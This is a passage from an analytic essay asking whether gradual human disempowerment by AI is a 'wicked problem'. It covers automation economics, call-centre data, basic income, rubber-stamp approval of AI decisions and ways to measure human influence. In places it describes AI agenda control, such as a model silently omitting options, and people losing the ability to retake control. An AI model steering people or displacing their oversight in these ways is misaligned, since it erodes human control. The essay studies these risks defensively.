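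In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay from other sources. The saving on each task, *s*, is then 0.7*w*, and the lost spending, *ℓ*, is 0.5 × 0.7 × *w*, or 0.35*w*. When there are very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them, even if every firm sees what is happening. A basic income doesn't change this, because it leaves the saving on each task the same. A tax on capital income doesn't change it either. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firms reduce the excess automation but don't eliminate it. They find that only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss the firm imposes on its rivals, does that.

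This problem has a clear statement, a measure of success and a solution, but it is a different problem from gradual disempowerment. In the same example, if *k* falls below 0.35*w*, joint profits are highest when the firms replace all their workers. The ideal tax would then let the whole sector automate, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also allow for a planner who gives some weight to workers' income as well as profits. A larger weight favours more human work, but somebody has to choose it, and the planner would still be considering workers' income rather than their influence.

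Rittel and Webber expected this. They wrote that in an optimisation model, the wicked part is deciding which solutions to allow and how to measure performance, and that the search for the best answer comes after someone has tamed the problem. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a recent example, turns AI governance into an optimisation problem with a minimum level of welfare. It concedes in its limitations section that several quantities the model holds fixed change together in practice, and that the economy could stay above the minimum while heading into a contraction.

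*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) presents a model closer to the production web. Workers' savings now fund part of the investment in new machines. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which the savings of those who own machines and AI cover all the investment that further automation needs. A planner could in principle check this condition by comparing the two amounts. However, Edhan and Hellman find that breakaway doesn't determine what happens to workers. More AI lowers total labour income if AI is a close enough substitute for people, and raises it otherwise. Pay in the remaining jobs can rise even as total labour income shrinks. So the economy could stop needing workers' savings while many workers still earned well, and whether that is alarming depends on which formulation of the problem you started with.

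Even labour's share of income, the obvious statistic to watch, means different things in different models. Kulveit and colleagues treat a falling share as a warning. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) presents a model in which the share can be too high for workers' own good, and estimates that more automation and a lower share would now raise average wages, but also inequality. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the share may collapse completely or stabilise, depending on the assumptions. The sources also disagree about the past. Kulveit and colleagues call the American share remarkably stable for over a century, while *Resolving the automation paradox* reports a fall from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. Different definitions, such as how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay, can explain part of such a gap.

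A tax on AI use is the clearest case of a remedy that depends on how the problem is formulated. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares gradual disempowerment to the situation of oil states, which live on oil revenue and so have little need of their citizens. It recommends taxing AI early, before governments lose the incentive to do so. This makes sense if the problem is that people will be poor, but if the problem is that the state no longer depends on people, the tax could make things worse, because it gives the state an income that doesn't come from them. The paper also describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those are rich countries whose citizens have little political say, so they look more like cases of relative disempowerment than absolute.

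Gradual disempowerment therefore fits the first criterion in part. Relative disempowerment meets the strong reading, because people who agreed on all the causes would still state the problem differently and look for different remedies. Absolute disempowerment doesn't, because whether people can afford food, housing and energy is a clear enough question, and the same figures on prices and incomes would be useful whatever remedy a government chose.

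### How to rescue a hypothesis

The ninth criterion is about causes. Rittel and Webber think that nobody can establish the correct explanation of a wicked problem, because people have more ways to save a hypothesis in policy disputes than in science. In science, as they describe it, a hypothesis implies that an effect must occur under certain conditions, and scientists reject the hypothesis if those conditions hold and the effect doesn't occur. In a policy dispute, people can instead keep the hypothesis by denying that the effect failed to occur or by blaming something else for its absence.

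Rittel and Webber give the example of a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Over the next few years, arrests and offences both rise, with offences rising slightly more slowly than national income. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would have risen even more without the new officers, that an unusual number of criminals arrived, or that it is too early to tell. They can also say that it worked, since the police arrested more people. Rittel and Webber conclude that the choice of explanation is logically arbitrary, and that people pick the one that best fits their intentions and the actions open to them.

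Scientists do this too, though. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. This was a respectable way to save a hypothesis because other people could check it. Researchers can now also check some of the excuses in the police example, such as "it would have been worse otherwise." In an experiment in Minneapolis at the end of the 1980s, researchers picked 55 of 110 high-crime spots at random, the police sent extra patrols there, and calls about crime fell relative to the other spots.

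On the weak reading of the ninth criterion, people can offer several explanations for a problem, each pointing to a different remedy. A leaking roof meets this reading. On the strong reading, planners can't realistically get evidence that would settle which explanation is right in time to choose a remedy. Ozone depletion doesn't meet the strong reading. After the discovery of the Antarctic hole, scientists had at least three explanations: chlorine from CFCs, winds that lifted ozone-poor air from below, and nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is very active. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and found that ozone dropped sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before these results came out, but governments had the results when they tightened the treaty.

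### Two sets of call-centre figures

Call centres are a good place to test this on AI, because people have long expected chatbots to replace the staff. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide employment at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier. Yet the Philippines, one of the biggest suppliers of this work, is still hiring. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites industry figures showing about 60,000 new jobs in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million.

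Suppose your hypothesis is that AI is taking call-centre jobs. The Philippine figures seem to count against it, but you can save it in the ways Rittel and Webber describe. You can say that hiring would have been stronger without AI, which Punongbayan allows is possible. You can say that it's too early, since the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI may not be good enough yet. Or you can say that the effect has already occurred. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that the country's revenue from exporting services is still rising while job growth slows. The industry has also cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, though Punongbayan thinks this partly corrects a target that was too ambitious.

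Someone who thinks AI is good for these jobs can read the same figures the other way. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the industry association presents the 1.68 million jobs as a sign of AI's positive effect. One plausible mechanism, which the economist Emma Harrington described to Fortune, is that AI may make it easier to trade labour between countries by making it easier to trade language. On that view, AI would help Filipino workers win jobs from workers in richer countries.

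The explanation does change the remedy. If AI is helping Filipinos compete, the government should train more people for call-centre work. If the growth is temporary and mass automation will follow, it should train them for other work. Punongbayan also mentions American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, which might slow hiring even before they become law. If those proposals are the main threat, trade negotiations could help more than training.

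### What better data would settle

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Employment can fall worldwide while rising in the Philippines if rich countries are losing jobs faster than the Philippines is gaining them, and Revelio Labs finds that the decline began in rich countries. The Philippine total also covers other outsourced office work, and it is for 2025, while the worldwide figures run into 2026. Comparing headcounts for each country, using one definition and the same dates, would be a fairly easy way to clear this up.

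It's harder to tell how much of the decline AI caused, but researchers can make progress. The worldwide total fell, so the jobs didn't just move from rich countries to poorer ones. Revelio Labs also compares call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT came out, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't be the reason. Other causes specific to call centres remain possible, such as companies steering customers towards apps and web forms. If employers introduced AI in some of their centres before others and published the results, researchers could better separate its effect from these causes and test the claim that hiring would have been stronger without it.

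Figures for past jobs can't show what better AI will do. Planners can wait and see, but that only helps if they can still act afterwards. The figures also don't establish how much a lost call-centre job matters for human influence, because that again depends on how the problem is formulated. The lost job is direct evidence if the problem is that the economy stops needing people, but almost irrelevant if the problem is who commands the AI.

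The ninth criterion looks stronger for whole economies. Despite official statistics every quarter, economists still disagree about how much of the long fall in labour's share of American income is due to automation, offshoring, weaker unions and the rise of a few dominant firms. An account of gradual disempowerment would also have to explain changes in culture and politics. Supporters of the hypothesis could explain away good news, because Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with strong growth and apparent prosperity, which might hide the loss of influence. Sceptics could just as easily attribute bad news to trends that are older than AI. Both sides could make such excuses harder by writing down in advance what would change their minds. For supporters, that might be an industry that AI has almost completely taken over but in which people have as much say as before.

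Gradual disempowerment therefore also meets the ninth criterion in part. Disputes about a single industry don't meet the strong reading, because better data and staggered introductions of AI could settle most of them within a few years. The strong reading does fit the larger question of why people are losing influence across the economy, culture and the state at once, because researchers can't compare the world with a similar one that has no AI. If the debate over labour's share of income is any guide, they could still be arguing about the cause decades after the trend began.

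## Is it a symptom of a higher-level problem? (criterion 8)

The eighth criterion is that one can regard every wicked problem as a symptom of another problem. Even if everybody agreed that people were losing influence because firms hand work to AI, a planner could still ask why firms do that, and then ask what causes those reasons.

Rittel and Webber define a problem as a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. To close the gap, a planner looks for its cause, but removing the cause is another, higher-level problem, and the first problem is a symptom of it. Street crime, for example, might be a symptom of poverty, wealth or general moral decay, each of which has its own causes. Rittel and Webber think no level is the natural one. The level at which planners tackle a problem depends on their self-confidence, because it can't be decided by logic.

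The choice of level matters because higher-level problems are broader and harder to do anything about, while a low-level fix may only treat a symptom. Rittel and Webber recommend settling a problem at as high a level as possible. They distrust incrementalism, taking small steps in the hope that they add up, because a small step can succeed and still make the higher-level problem harder to deal with. They also expect people inside an organisation to define its problems at too low a level. A police chief asked about the problems of the police, they write, will probably demand better hardware. Similarly, an AI company worried about gradual disempowerment might offer a more reliable model, although people could lose their influence to reliable models too.

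### When a fix makes things worse

One objection to this criterion is that anything with a cause is a symptom of something. A flat tyre is a symptom of a nail in the road, which is a symptom of a careless builder, but a mechanic can still change the tyre. On the weak reading, a problem meets the criterion if its cause is also a problem, and Arrhenius and Roussos are right to include it among the criteria that seem to hold for all social policy problems.

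But the warning about low-level fixes doesn't apply to every problem. Changing a tyre, for example, doesn't make builders any more careless. On the strong reading, a problem meets the criterion if an obvious remedy would do what it was meant to do but make a higher-level problem harder to solve.

Ozone depletion doesn't meet the strong reading. You could call it a symptom of an industry that sold chemicals before anyone knew what they did in the atmosphere, or of a world with no authority over polluters. Governments acted at a much lower level, by restricting a list of chemicals. If anything, this made the higher-level problem easier, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases and replacing them slowed warming overall. Some of the substitutes also warmed the planet, which looks like the kind of harm that Rittel and Webber had in mind, but governments already had a treaty to amend when they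 acted on those substitutes in 2016.

### From one firm to the whole world

A freight company might let an AI system choose its routes and suppliers. At the lowest level, the problem is that its managers no longer make these decisions, and the remedy is to have a manager check each one. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such decisions better and faster than people do, so the checks would slow the company down and raise its costs, and rivals that skip them could charge less.

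The problem now looks like a symptom of competition between firms. A government could require every freight company in the country to keep the checks, so that none loses business to another. But the country's exporters would then pay more for freight than their foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

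The higher-level problem is competition between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states put their own strength first because no central authority will protect them, even if they don't want to dominate anyone. AI that automates labour could become the source of economic competitiveness, so a government that held it back might risk its country's security as well as its growth. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to the state's own work, arguing that a country that relies on people for defence or regulation may fall behind one that doesn't. They warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

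Some historical evidence supports this step. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states and competition was stronger. It also finds that changes in this balance came before changes in adoption. But a railway or a power grid makes a country's people more useful to its government. Governments might be slower to adopt a technology that makes their people less useful, and the historical record offers little evidence about that.

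Kulveit and colleagues cite two works on how much choice competition leaves people. Allan Dafoe wrote in 2015 about technological determinism, roughly the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. He argued that people can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while, but that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale. So the freight company can keep its human managers this year, but the industry may still lose them within a generation. MacInnes and co-authors (2024) argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." A technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it helps unequal states compete.

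"Mandatory" seems too strong. Many countries have paid holidays and limits on working hours, which reduce their output somewhat, and they have survived. The argument only works if the advantage from AI is so large that no country could give up even part of it and survive. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, but it's a prediction about AI and doesn't follow from competition alone.

At the next level, states compete because no institution can bind them all. A planner could try to create one, though whoever ran it would be dangerously powerful. The planner could also ask why states haven't created one already, and would probably conclude that they don't trust each other. The planner, who set out to keep a freight manager in charge of some lorries, would then be trying to end distrust between nations.

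Planners don't always have to solve the highest-level problem first. In 1987, as now, no world authority could bind governments, but they bound themselves through the Montreal Protocol. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. A treaty on AI could do the same, but its members would have to give up much more than the refrigerants restricted by the Montreal Protocol.

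### Is AI itself the natural level?

Firms and states competed long before AI, and the competition often helped ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. So competition alone can't explain a loss of influence. Perhaps AI is the problem's natural level after all, since the loss wouldn't occur without capable AI.

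Much of what Kulveit and colleagues write supports this. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and a calculator was no use without somebody who knew what to calculate. The printing press changed how culture spread, but people still had to write the books and want to read them. AI might replace people in nearly all of these roles and in the work of the state. *The Veto Variable* also describes a route to disempowerment that doesn't require competition.

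This is a good reason to think that Rittel and Webber exaggerate. A cause that every route shares is a better target than one that only some share, however confident the planner is. The claim needs a small qualification, because citizens of states funded by oil revenue can have little influence even without AI, though nobody expects oil to have this effect worldwide.

But a necessary cause isn't always one you can do much about. Every house fire needs oxygen, but fire inspectors look at the wiring. To stop capable AI, a planner would have to ask why companies and states are building it, and they are doing so largely because they are competing with each other. This leads back to the problems of the freight company and its government in the previous section.

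CFCs were a natural level at which to tackle ozone depletion because companies could find other chemicals that did the same job without destroying ozone. But AI threatens people's influence by doing their work better or more cheaply, which is also what customers pay for. The equivalent of a CFC substitute would be an AI system that made people more productive without making them unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to tell such systems from ones that do make people unnecessary. An answer would give planners something much closer to a natural level.

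### An income for everyone

As wages disappear, households have less to spend. The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. In a made-up example, a country produces goods and services worth 100 billion a year, of which 60 billion goes to wages and 40 billion to profits, and the government taxes both at 30 per cent. Then AI takes over all the work, and output rises to 150 billion, all of it profit. The government raises the tax to 50 per cent, which brings in 75 billion, and pays out 45 billion as a basic income.

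| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What workers' households have to spend | 42 billion | 45 billion |
| What the owners of companies keep | 28 billion | 75 billion |
| What the government has for everything else | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from people's work | 60% | 0% |

The remedy has worked as intended. Households are slightly better off, owners are much better off, and the government can afford the same schools and hospitals as before. But people can no longer threaten most of the government's revenue with a general strike, because they have no work to stop, while the government could threaten to cut payments to a city that protested. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People have solved an economic problem by relying more on the state at a time when it has less reason to listen to them.

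Rittel and Webber gave a smaller example of the same thing in 1973. An office computerises an administrative process, which cuts costs and makes the work easier. But reorganising the office becomes harder, because the perfected system reinforces the existing structure and makes changes more expensive. The people who control the information also gain power, and they may use it to prevent changes to their roles.

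In both cases the fix does damage because it works. If the computers kept crashing or the basic income were too small to live on, people would keep demanding something better. The office's problem is easier to correct, though, because its head can overrule whoever runs the computers. In the 1990s many companies took the introduction of new software as a chance to reorganise. Only citizens can overrule a democratic government, and the basic income has weakened their position.

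Pensioners complicate this argument. They live largely on state payments and do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. So depending on the state doesn't make people powerless while elections still decide who governs. But the state still needs today's workers, who expect to draw pensions themselves one day. We don't know whether votes would protect people as well if the state needed nobody's work.

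A better design might help. If governments taxed AI early, as *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends, voters could write the payment into a constitution while the state still needed them, but they would have to hold later governments to it. The state could also give everybody shares in AI companies, so that the income never passed through its budget. But shareholders need courts that enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that people become too weak to preserve their property rights, and Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

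Kulveit and colleagues describe similar shifts between the state and culture, though more speculatively. If the state protects people from harmful AI content, it gains power over what they read and think. If citizens get more direct power over the state, the state becomes more vulnerable to AI's effects on culture. The burden can therefore move from the state to culture and back. Rittel and Webber's advice to work at as high a level as possible doesn't help here, because neither system is above the other.

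Not every low-level remedy has this effect. A law that kept human judges and soldiers would leave the government dependent on people who can refuse an order, although it might make the country less competitive. Publishing how many major corporate decisions AI makes would be useful at any level. The danger comes from remedies that replace people's income but not their usefulness, such as a basic income, which is one of the first things a government is likely to try.

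If events go as Kulveit and colleagues expect, gradual disempowerment fits the eighth criterion, including the strong reading, which ozone depletion doesn't meet. The main reason for doubt is that voters who live on AI profits might be able to defend their payments as well as pensioners defend theirs. A universal income would then no longer be an example of a harmful fix, and the case for the strong reading would be much weaker.

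## Can anyone tell when the problem is solved? (criteria 2 and 4)

A government that introduces a basic income, or passes a law reserving certain decisions for people, will want to know whether the policy has worked and when it can move on to other problems. According to Rittel and Webber's second and fourth criteria, it cannot find out either of these things if the problem is wicked.

### When to stop, and what worked

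The second criterion is that a wicked problem has no stopping rule. Rittel and Webber argue that planners come to understand such a problem by working on solutions, and that they have no way to tell when they understand it well enough. They add that causes and effects run on without end through connected systems, so a planner "can always do better". The fourth criterion is that there is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution already in practice. Later harms may outweigh all the benefits so far, so that people would have been better off without the plan.

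A problem can meet one of these criteria and not the other. A jury stops when it reaches a verdict, but it has no test for whether the verdict was right. A water company can test its water every day, but its work is never finished.

Leech and colleagues give supplying a city with water as an example of a problem that isn't wicked. That work never ends, so endless work can't be enough to meet the second criterion. But a water company has a standard for what counts as enough. The World Health Organization's guideline, for instance, is that a 100-millilitre sample of drinking water should contain no detectable *E. coli*. On a strong reading of the second criterion, planners have no such standard, not even a temporary one. On a strong reading of the fourth, they can't get evidence that an intervention is working while they can still act on it. The weak readings are that people stop for outside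 reasons and that nobody can trace every consequence, and both are true of any policy.

Ozone depletion meets neither strong reading. Governments can compare today's ozone with its 1980 level. The choice of year is partly a convention, since some ozone had already disappeared by then, but it gives everyone the same target. Governments could also learn whether the Montreal Protocol was working without waiting for the ozone layer to recover. By the mid-1990s, scientists sampling the air had found that the concentration of one of the main CFCs was starting to fall.

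### What Kulveit and colleagues would count

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues want to track labour's share of output, against an American baseline of about 60 per cent, and to count AI's share separately. They also want to track the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Their political measures include the part AI plays in courts and policy-making, whether democratic procedures still change outcomes, and the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

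All of this would be worth publishing, but it wouldn't be a safe target for a government. A government could keep consumer spending at about 70 per cent of GDP, today's American level, by paying everyone a basic income after they had all lost their jobs. The American figure also includes treatment that public health insurance pays for, so it isn't purely a measure of what people choose to buy.

The cultural and political measures have similar gaps. A director might plan every shot of a film that AI then generates, while a human presenter reads news that AI selected and wrote. A simple count could easily class the film as AI content and the news as human, although the director has far more influence than the presenter does. AI might also draft short, plain laws whose effects only other AI systems could predict.

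Growth makes relative disempowerment especially hard to see. In a hypothetical economy, annual output doubles from 100 billion to 200 billion, while labour's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent and consumer spending's share falls from 70 to 50 per cent. Workers' total pay still rises from 60 billion to 80 billion, and consumer spending rises from 70 billion to 100 billion. Most of the figures that voters and ministers usually worry about have improved. Owners' income has tripled, from 40 billion to 120 billion, which gives them much more to spend on lobbying, but this doesn't appear on workers' payslips. A planner who tracked shares instead of amounts would notice the change, but would then have to persuade workers whose total pay had risen by a third that something was wrong.

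### Approving 99.9 per cent of decisions

An insurer hands its claims decisions to AI, but the law requires a person to approve each one, so the insurer keeps 500 claims staff on full pay. Each of them handles about one decision a minute, or 480 a day, and accepts 99.9 per cent, overruling the AI roughly once every two working days. Labour's share of the insurer's income hasn't changed, the staff spend their wages as before, and officially AI makes none of the company's decisions.

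In practice the staff decide very little. A strike would still stop the payments, but only because of the law, which the insurer could ask the government to suspend.

Even conscientious staff might end up like this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They connect it to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. An employer may not mind, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against putting people into a chain of decisions merely to absorb the liability. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines something similar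 happening to a whole state, where elections continue and the representatives ratify what algorithms recommend.

But the figure of 99.9 per cent doesn't prove any of this, because the AI might have learned to decide exactly as the staff would. To tell the difference, the insurer could slip in some decisions that it knows are wrong. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the insurer's staff catch nearly all the planted errors, they accept so many decisions because the AI is good, but if they miss most of them, their approval is a formality.

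This only tests for errors that somebody has already defined. The staff might catch every miscalculated payment and still have no say in which kinds of claim the insurer rejects. To measure their influence, we'd need to know what would have happened if they had wanted something else, and we can't learn that by counting the decisions they did make.

### Measuring power itself

Some researchers have tried to define power mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for a good measure of power. The measure shouldn't depend on assumptions about how likely people are to have particular goals, it should capture steering rather than luck, its values of zero and one should have a clear meaning, and it should support an index of how much power somebody has lost.

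POWER, a measure Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages the best results a person could achieve for each of many possible goals. The score depends on how likely you assume each goal is. It also counts good fortune as control, so a pensioner who received lavish care from AI systems would score well without deciding anything.

An older measure called empowerment avoids both faults. It is the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about what happens next. If *n* actions reliably lead to *n* different outcomes, it comes to log₂ *n* bits. Someone who can flip one of eight switches, each lighting a different lamp, has 3 bits. Someone whose casting vote chooses between two governments has 1 bit, if we count only which government takes office. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects empowerment as the basis for an index of loss because the measure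 has no connection to what people want.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, look at groups instead. They note that no metric for the erosion of human decision-making is widely accepted, and they propose tracking decisive coalitions, groups that get their way if their members agree. On a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members can pass a motion, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they take a third, people can't pass anything without an AI's vote, and the three AI systems can pass anything on their own.

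Moon and Boudreaux's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A jury that has to be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, so the number alone isn't alarming. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also track who the members are. But all five members of the committee might be human and choose freely among three options that an AI picked for them, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says this would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

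Even a measure that dealt with all of this would need someone to choose its weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but accepts that any assessment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. In *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank paper unrelated to AI, Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) conclude that any measurement of empowerment should use locally defined variables. If they are right, a worldwide index would be very hard to build.

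### What people do with AI now

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied the narrower question of how often a conversation with an AI model could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this situational disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

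The model rated 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having a severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user's regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

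These figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one step of a human's in more than 95 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell it.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average. Ratings were much lower only when users showed signs of having acted or made judgments against their own values. User satisfaction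 would therefore be a bad measure of influence, for much the same reason that economic growth would be.

Experiments are better than chat records at showing what AI causes. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. This is evidence that AI influences people, but not necessarily that it disempowers them, since people also follow their doctors' advice.

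An Anthropic study of Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs software, is closer to the insurer's problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users do so more often, and don't intervene much more than beginners. They may trust it too much, or it may have earned their trust, since the product improved during the same period. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people puts average use at 20 hours a week, but heavy use doesn't show who is in control either. The insurer could use the kind of record that *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes, which would show which parts of a task people hand over, how they check the results and when they take control back.

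### From users to societies

A government that added up such results still wouldn't know how much influence its people had. Sharma and colleagues would count even a prisoner as empowered if the prisoner understood the situation and acted on their own values. Everyone could be empowered in this sense while the economy stopped needing them, and the researchers accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

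They also argue that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Someone who has GPS loses nothing that matters to them when they can no longer navigate by the stars. I expect this to be less true of a whole society, because it may need the skills it loses to take back control.

Studies of single conversations also miss effects that many conversations share. A million voters might ask the same model to compare the parties' housing policies, and it might leave out the same small party every time. Each answer could be accurate and helpful about the parties it covered, but the repeated omission could still change the election result.

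Political scientists have tried to measure influence over whole societies by comparing what people want with what they get. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the two on 1,779 policy questions in the United States and concluded that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that middle earners and the rich agree on about nine in ten of those questions, which makes it hard to tell who got their way. AI could make influence even harder to measure. If it shapes both what people want and what governments do, the two might match almost perfectly, and the public would look powerful even if it had little influence.

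### An end point, but only for failure

There is no point at which the problem is solved for good, because people who keep their influence this year can lose it next year. The problem would end, in a sense, only if people lost their influence permanently.

Conservationists face the same asymmetry, because extinction is permanent but a species that has been saved can become endangered again. They still have stopping rules. In the early 1960s, fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles were nesting in the United States outside Alaska. By 2007 there were nearly 10,000. The emergency was over, and the government took the eagle off its list of threatened species, though other laws still protect it.

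So the asymmetry doesn't rule out a stopping rule, but it does mean that planners need a safety margin. For eagles, they can measure that margin by counting birds. Nobody has a comparable unit for human influence. Even a planner who cares only about absolute disempowerment has to measure influence. It wouldn't be safe to stop once everyone could afford the basics, because people's safety margin is their influence.

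One possible standard is that people have enough influence as long as they could get more of it back. People who disagree about how much say a pensioner should have might accept this, because it leaves that question open. But every new generation of AI changes what people would have to do to regain influence. A society that could manage without AI today might not be able to in five years, so planners can't use the standard to work out how large a margin they need.

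Gradual disempowerment therefore fits the second criterion, even under the strong reading. That conclusion would change if researchers found a margin that planners could count, as conservationists count breeding pairs.

Even failure might be hard to recognise, because nobody can tell while people are losing influence whether the loss is permanent. In early 1989 few East Germans had any obvious way to regain influence over their state, yet the Berlin Wall was open by the end of the year. RAND gives reasons why a loss of influence to AI might last longer: the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. A society could therefore pass the point of no return without noticing.

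### Tests that an intervention can fail

Planners can find out that something isn't working without proof that a success would last. Similarly, a doctor can often see that a treatment has failed, even though they can't prove that a patient will stay healthy.

For example, a benefits office could run without its AI for one week a year, as hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers go down. The office passes for that year if it can still pay people. If it can't, whatever law was supposed to keep it under human control has failed. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which also means keeping the necessary expertise. Planted errors would similarly test the insurer's claims staff.

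RAND also suggests watching trends, such as how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. These trends are weaker evidence than a drill, since people may override AI less because it has improved. But a steep fall in overrides would be a good reason to run a drill. Boudreaux and his colleagues are also working on "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as existing tests assess the risk of cyberattacks.

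Such warnings could still come too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that people might not detect subtle decreases in control before they have ceded their authority. It suggests that long-term studies could detect the loss earlier, once researchers have defined it more clearly. Drills at single offices might also miss the loss if any one office could manage for a week but all of them couldn't at the same time.

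The fourth criterion therefore partly fits. Its strong reading holds for society as a whole, because planners have no measure that would show in time that people were keeping enough influence. It doesn't hold for many individual safeguards, because a drill or a few planted errors can reveal within weeks that a safeguard isn't working.

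## Who judges a solution, and who answers for it? (criteria 3 and 10)

A drill can show whether a benefits office still works without its AI, but not whether people would be better off if the office gave the AI up, or who should take the blame if they weren't. Rittel and Webber's third criterion concerns who judges an intervention, and their tenth concerns who answers for it.

### Why no judge has the last word

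The third criterion is that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, rather than true or false. When a chemist proposes a structure for a compound, other chemists can check it by rules they all accept, and they normally reach the same answer. Rittel and Webber think a plan for a city is different because many people are entitled to judge it, and each does so by their own interests and values. None of them has the power to set a rule for deciding who is correct.

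A vote decides what a democratic government does, but it doesn't supply such a rule, because the losers can go on thinking that the plan is bad. Voting may not even give a consistent answer. Suppose a country has three options for its public services: people make every decision, AI decides but a citizens' panel can overrule it, or AI decides alone and everybody gets a cheque from the savings. The voters fall into three equal groups.

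| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants people in charge | People decide | Panel | Cheque |
| Wants efficiency with a safeguard | Panel | Cheque | People decide |
| Wants the money and dislikes panels | Cheque | People decide | Panel |

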